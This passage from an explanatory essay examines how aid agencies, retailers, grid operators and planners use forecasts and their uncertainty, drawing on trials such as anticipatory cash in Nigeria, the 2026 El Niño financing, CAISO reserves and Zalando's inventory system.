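Farmers respond to the dates in a message and to their trust in its sender, so the Telangana results might well carry over to an AI forecast that is as accurate and arrives as early. But the 2025 messages went out two to four weeks before the rains instead of 40 days, which left less time to rent land or change crops. J-PAL's *Disseminating weather forecasts to farmers to promote climate adaptation* describes planned experiments in India that would compare forecasts alone with forecasts plus farming advice, which should help separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the advice.

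### Cash before or after a flood

Aid agencies usually send cash after a disaster, but some now send it when a forecast passes a set threshold. *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, compared the two approaches in Adamawa, a flood-prone state in north-east Nigeria. It gave each of 1,450 households a single payment of 195,000 naira, about $400. A randomly chosen half received it on 27 and 28 July 2022, after river levels and the forecast probability of a flood had passed agreed limits. The other half received it on 7 November, after the flood.

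Both groups also received flood warnings through community workers. The trial therefore measures the effect of paying earlier, not the effect of the warnings or of cash compared with no cash, since every household received both. Forecast uncertainty entered through the trigger, and the organisation does not report including probabilities in the warnings to households.

Households that received cash early took more precautions, such as harvesting early, storing food and moving their families. They were less likely to cut meals, borrow for food or sell animals to get by, and they invested more in livestock and farm equipment. But early payment made no significant difference to food security, non-food spending or reported well-being.

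In December, about 94% of households in each group had acceptable diets, up from 35–37% in the spring. This rise does not show that the cash worked, because every group received cash and much of the harvest took place between the two surveys.

The timing of the payments also makes the comparison harder to interpret. The late payment arrived about two months later than planned because the flood lasted so long and roads were difficult, according to the organisation's project page, *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Some of the benefit of early cash may therefore come from avoiding an unusually slow response. By the December survey, the early group had also had more than four months to buy animals and tools, while the late group had had only about five weeks and may have bought more later.

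To measure what the forecast contributes, an agency could add a third group of households and pay them on a fixed date before every flood season. If they did as well as the households paid when the forecast triggered it, the result would show that early cash helps but that using the forecast to time it adds little. A forecast should be more useful where floods are rare, since paying before every season would then waste most of the money. A trial in one flood year also does not measure the cost of false alarms, when households receive cash for a flood that does not come.

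The best-known study of early cash was not a randomised trial. When a severe flood was forecast on Bangladesh's Jamuna river in July 2020, the World Food Programme sent cash to thousands of households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid, and found that recipients were less likely to go a day without eating. The unpaid households may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. The study also compared cash with no cash, rather than with cash sent after the flood, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

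### Ordering systems at Amazon and JD.com

Online retailers can run field tests more easily than aid agencies, because they can apply one ordering system to some products and another to the rest. Two early tests involved systems that learn how much to order directly from past data. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes how JD.com, a Chinese retailer, trained a neural network to copy the orders that would have been best in hindsight. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes Amazon's system, which learned by placing simulated orders against past demand and adjusting its rule to earn more.

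In JD.com's field experiment, the new system lowered the costs of holding stock and of running out, compared with the company's existing practice. In Amazon's test, the company's system reduced stock without a detectable loss of revenue. Both companies are large and have long sales records, so a smaller firm might gain less.

Neither test isolates the value of a better forecast, because each company replaced its forecast and its ordering rule together. The VN2 contest left the same question open. A company could answer it with four groups of products:

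| | Existing ordering rule | New ordering rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Existing forecast** | Current system | Effect of the rule alone |
| **New forecast** | Effect of the forecast alone | Effect of both |

Swapping the forecast works only in systems that forecast and order in separate steps, not in a network that goes straight from data to an order. Such a network also gives planners no estimate of uncertainty, only an order that reflects the costs used in training. If the oxygen manager relied on one, she could not tell whether a large order reflected high expected demand or an unusually uncertain week.

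Tests on products can also mislead when the products affect one another. If a shop runs out of one brand of coffee under the new system, some customers will buy a brand that the old system manages, which inflates the old system's sales. If the new system orders less, it may free warehouse space for products under the old system. Retailers can reduce the effect of customers switching brands by assigning whole categories of similar products to the same system, though this leaves fewer independent units to compare.

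## Operating records and surveys

Most organisations that use forecasts never run a trial, but their budgets, plans, order histories and survey answers show what they did with the forecasts.

### A trigger that never fired

In Turkana, a dry region of Kenya, the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing to pay 1,300 households before a drought or flood. Labeille and Kirby (2026) report in *The Price of Preparedness* that a team of eight assessed need, registered the households and watched government forecasts for an agreed threshold. The forecasts never reached it, so nobody received cash. The programme still cost about $112,000, or $86 per household.

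Whether that money was wasted depends on how often the trigger would fire over several years. Suppose it fires in one season out of four and releases $400 per household, the amount the same organisation paid in Nigeria. Anticipation Hub's *El Niño 2026–2027*, a joint statement by aid agencies, estimates that a dollar delivered early in southern Africa's 2023–24 drought was worth $1.30 delivered late. At that rate, paying early is worth an extra $120 per household when the trigger fires, or $30 per season on average. The programme would not, on average, recover its $86 in one season, but it would roughly break even if it could reuse its register for three seasons with no upkeep. The $1.30 estimate comes from agencies that run such programmes and want money for them, so I would treat it as optimistic.

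In Somalia, forecasters issued increasingly dire warnings for 11 months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, but most of the international response came only after the declaration. Nearly 260,000 people died, half of them children under five. The UN attributes part of that toll to the delay, but the records cannot show how many people an earlier response would have saved, because no comparable famine received an early response.

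The Somali warnings did not commit anyone to act. Aid agencies have since tried to fix this with frameworks, which CERF (2025), the UN's emergency fund, describes as having four parts: a trigger, a plan of action, money set aside in advance, and a way to learn from the result. By late 2025 the fund had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries. Labeille and Kirby report that less than 0.5% of humanitarian funding still goes out before a shock, against a target of 5% that donors and agencies discussed in 2024.

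### False alarms and misses

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) works through an example in which a flood warning service for a river town applies the cost-loss rule, with the harm of missed floods and false alarms judged by the residents who would bear it. Residents say that failing to warn of a 3-metre flood is about as bad as a false alarm, so the service should warn at a 50% chance. They judge a miss to be three times as bad as a false alarm for a 4-metre flood and four times as bad for a 6-metre flood, which lowers the threshold to 25% and 20% respectively.

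Suppose an agency has a well-calibrated set of 100 past seasonal drought forecasts. Fifty put the chance of drought at 4%, twenty at 15%, fifteen at 40%, ten at 60% and five at 80%. Drought followed in 21 of the 100 seasons. The last three columns show the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1 unit.

| Act when the chance is at least | Times acted | False alarms | Misses | Harm if a miss counts 1 | If a miss counts 4 | If a miss counts 10 |
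| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 50 | 31 | 2 | 33 | 39 | 51 |
| 40% | 30 | 14 | 5 | 19 | 34 | 64 |
| 60% | 15 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 49 | 115 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 69 | 171 |

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act on every forecast of 40% or more. It will then act unnecessarily 14 times out of 30. A donor who cancelled the programme after its first false alarm would be punishing the agency for following the right rule.

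Agencies can also reduce the harm of false alarms by choosing actions that help people even if no disaster follows. The Uganda Red Cross acted on a flood forecast in April 2016 and no disaster followed. Climate Centre's *Smarter spending could tackle disasters in Uganda before they happen* quotes a staff member who says the trenches still carried rainwater to gardens and people still used the soap. Because of the risk of false alarms, the Uganda Red Cross mainly chose actions like these and avoided asking people to move or uproot their crops. If such benefits halve the harm of a false alarm, a miss becomes eight times as bad as a false alarm instead of four times, and the threshold for acting falls from 20% to 11%. In the table's example, acting on the 15% forecasts then becomes worthwhile.

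*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, a method paper based on the same Ugandan project, counts hits and false alarms separately for each action and takes account of how long the action stays useful and how willing the agency is to act "in vain". If a flood comes two weeks late, a trench that lasts a month is still useful, but a two-day evacuation has been wasted.

A trigger can fail for reasons that changing its threshold won't fix. GAD's *Malawi Dry Spell Anticipatory Action Trigger QA review* examined a pilot that aimed to act before dry spells. The forecasts could detect most dry spells, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. The analysis also found no good evidence that dry spells coincided with need, so help might have come at the wrong times even with a perfect forecast. In Ethiopia, *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021)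 found that help was late after the trigger fired because the people who designed the trigger had worked too separately from those choosing recipients.

### The 2026 El Niño

El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others, is predictable further in advance than most hazards. Before the 2026 event began, the US Climate Prediction Center put the chance of El Niño at 82% for May to July and 96% for the following winter, according to the Anticipation Hub. Forecasters put the chance of a strong or very strong event at two in three.

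Some money was released very early, through advance arrangements of a kind Somalia lacked in 2011. In March, frameworks in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador released $10.5 million to protect up to 145,000 people, as PreventionWeb's *El Niño 2026* describes. By early June, five frameworks had been activated and the UN had paid out $17.4 million of the $60 million it had arranged in advance, according to *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026), a briefing by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

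But the sums were small next to the need. In June the UN's two food agencies asked for $202 million to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries. FAO's *Bracing for El Niño* reports that they could already cover 1.2 million of these people and needed $167 million for the rest. The appeal had received about $40 million by 25 September, according to *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter. If that includes the $35 million or so that the agencies seem to have had at the start, donors had added only about $5 million in three months.

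In July, Fletcher announced in *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* (2026) that the emergency fund was ready to pay out up to $100 million. In October, he released more than $50 million for 11 countries and called the next two weeks critical (allAfrica, *UN Agencies Appeal for Help to Protect Weakest From Unprecedented El Niño*, 2026).

In Honduras, the trigger determined when agencies released drought aid, but not how much. The framework held $4 million for up to 65,000 people, and it activated in March as planned. By September both of the year's plantings were failing, and the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people, about eight times as many as the plan had covered. The agencies had fixed the plan's size long before anyone knew how bad the drought would be, so they would have released the same $4 million ahead of a mild one. A framework with two or three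 thresholds, each releasing a larger sum, would make more use of the forecast, but only if donors had set the larger sums aside.

The agencies' forecasts of need also lacked ranges. WFP's *World Food Programme ramps up preparedness and response plans* used past events, existing hunger figures and expert judgement to project that El Niño could push at least 49 million more people into acute hunger by the end of 2027. It gave no upper figure, although it estimated that the 2015–16 event affected 60 to 100 million people. WFP is also collecting less data for such estimates. It surveyed about 1.1 million households in 2024, 800,000 in 2025 and fewer still in 2026, according to Bonik Barta's *Strong El Niño could push 49 million more people into acute hunger*.

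This El Niño may also be stronger than any in the record that forecasters used to test their methods. The UN's weather agency expected the Pacific to reach as much as 3.8°C above average (WMO, 2026). The agency declares an El Niño at 0.5°C, and earlier extremes reached about 3°C. A backtest cannot show how well a trigger or an interval would work in conditions outside that record.

Agencies often claim that each dollar spent early saves between $3 and $7, but most of the evidence lacks a comparison group. For example, WFP credits early warning and action with reducing deaths in Somalia's floods from about 2,300 in 1997 to 118 in 2023, but roads, phones, the size of the floods and much else also changed in those 26 years. Randomised trials of early cash give more reliable but more modest results. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* reports that no study in one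 large review followed households for more than six months.

### Reserves on the electricity grid

Grid operators use forecast uncertainty more routinely than aid agencies do. Supply must match demand at every moment, so operators pay power stations and batteries to stand ready in case a forecast is wrong. They usually forecast net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output.

California's operator, CAISO, buys this spare capacity through its flexible ramping product. It sets the upward requirement at the 97.5th percentile of its net-load forecast errors and the downward requirement at the 2.5th. It used to take these percentiles from recent errors at the same time of day. Since 2023 it has estimated them by quantile regression on its demand, wind and solar forecasts, so the requirements change with the weather. Belgium's operator, Elia, recalculates its reserve every day for the next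 day, aiming to cover 99% of possible imbalances.

The gain from this can be large when uncertainty varies a lot. Suppose the standard deviation of forecast errors is 300 megawatts in the half of all hours with clear skies and 900 megawatts in the half with passing clouds.

| Method | Reserve in clear hours | Reserve in cloudy hours | Average | Chance of falling short, clear | Chance of falling short, cloudy |
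| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 97.5th percentile for all hours | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,480 | almost 0% | 5% |
| Separate percentile for each kind of hour | 588 | 1,764 | 1,176 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The two methods fall short equally often overall, but the second requires a fifth less reserve. It also moves reserve to the hours that need it, the same correction the steady and uncertain districts needed.

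Under the newsvendor rule, reserve should be set at the 97.5th percentile of forecast errors if a missing megawatt costs 39 times as much as an unused one, and at the 99th if it costs 99 times as much. Operators mostly take these levels from reliability standards, not from an estimate of the costs. They can check from their records whether the reserve covered the errors. The records are much less useful for estimating how many blackouts a different level would have caused, because large blackouts are so rare.

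### Speculative requests for power

Forecasts of electricity demand years ahead depend heavily on data centres, and their range is too wide for a utility deciding whether to build a power line. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centres would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023.

Many utilities start their demand forecasts from the requests that developers have filed, which overstate demand. A developer may ask several utilities for power for one project, or ask for more than it will use. In April 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, published the utilities' forecasts of peak demand in 2031, which added up to 218 gigawatts, compared with a state record of about 86. ERCOT also published an adjusted forecast of 145 gigawatts, which assumed that projects would arrive late and that data centres would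 draw about half the power they had requested.

Halving the requests corrects the average but doesn't show the spread. Suppose a utility has ten requests for one gigawatt each, and each project has an even chance of going ahead. The expected demand is 5 gigawatts. If the projects are independent, the 0.9 quantile is 7 gigawatts. If they all depend on the same boom, so that demand is either 0 or 10 gigawatts, the 0.9 quantile is 10. The utility would do better to publish such a range, with the assumption behind it, and to ask developers for deposits, which would deter some of the speculative requests, because customers otherwise pay for lines that nobody uses.

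### Zalando's ordering system

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, holds stock for other merchants and recommends when they should send more. Every week it forecasts demand for about 5 million items over the next 12 weeks (Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues, 2025, *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system*). *A practical approach to replenishment optimization with extended (R, s, Q) policy* (Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues, 2025) explains that boosted trees make the forecast and conformal prediction turns it into 39 quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%.

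For each item, the system then works through these steps:

1. Propose a plan: the date and size of the next order, a stock level at which to reorder, the size of later orders, and a date after which to stop ordering because the season is ending.
2. Simulate 12 weeks under that plan 500 times, drawing demand, customer returns and delivery times at random from their forecast distributions.
3. Add up the costs of storage, shipping, returns and lost sales in each run.
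4. Try other plans, and keep the one whose 75th-percentile cost is lowest.

The last step makes the system account for fairly bad outcomes as well as average ones, which does not always mean ordering more. With the oxygen manager's costs and bell curve, minimising the 75th-percentile cost gives an order of 114 cylinders, slightly below the 117 that minimises the average cost. At Zalando, this step did raise stock, probably because many things besides demand can go wrong over 12 weeks.

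The company replayed a year of decisions, from October 2023, for about 800 merchants and 2 million articles. It compared the system's orders with those the merchants had placed. The system's orders met 91% of demand by value, against about 74% for the merchants, and raised the value of goods sold by 22%. About three-quarters of the merchants did better. Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Announcement*, also report what happened when they removed parts of the system:

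| Forecast | Cost to minimise | Gain in sales over the merchants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full distribution | 75th percentile | 22.1% |
| Full distribution | Average | 19.0% |
| Point forecast | 75th percentile | 6.4% |

This comparison separates the effect of the forecast from that of the decision rule, which the VN2 contest and the tests at Amazon and JD.com could not do. Most of the gain disappears without the forecast distribution.

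The 22% is probably too high an estimate of what merchants would earn. The researchers had to estimate how much more merchants would have sold of items that ran out. They also treated every item as independent, so the replay may count two sales when a customer switched from one shirt to another. The merchants may have had reasons for ordering less, such as a shortage of cash. The researchers also assumed that merchants follow every recommendation, but Zalando leaves the decision to them. A trial that offered the system to some merchants and not others would settle most of these doubts.

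Merchants see only the date and size of the next order. Given the results of the road-salting experiments, Zalando might gain from also showing merchants how likely they are to run out of stock with and without that order.

### What planners do to forecasts

Planners often change a forecast before they use it. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and two colleagues analysed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies that recorded both the computer's forecast and the planner's revision. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

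People usually need a reason to make a large change to the computer's forecast, such as a promotion missing from the computer's data, but a small change may be mainly a reaction to last month's error. The upward bias in these changes adds to the cost of stock because many firms add a safety buffer to the revised forecast. They then pay for two margins, as the hospital did when its forecaster feared blame for shortages.

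Operating records that contain two forecasts for the same product and month are better evidence than most, because readers can compare the forecasts. But shortages hide demand, which can make a low forecast look accurate.

Surveys suggest that few planners used intervals in the past. Douglas Dalrymple's 1987 survey of 134 American companies found that 48% did not use them for sales forecasts and only 10% usually did. Those figures are nearly forty years old, and software now produces intervals by default, but planners may not read them. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters for a 2007 paper and studied four companies closely. They found heavy reliance on unstructured judgement and too little use of statistical methods. The companies also often failed to separate forecasts from decisions, so a number labelled "forecast" might already include a sales target or a safety margin. An interval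 around such a number would mean little, because it would be unclear which outcome the interval was meant to contain.
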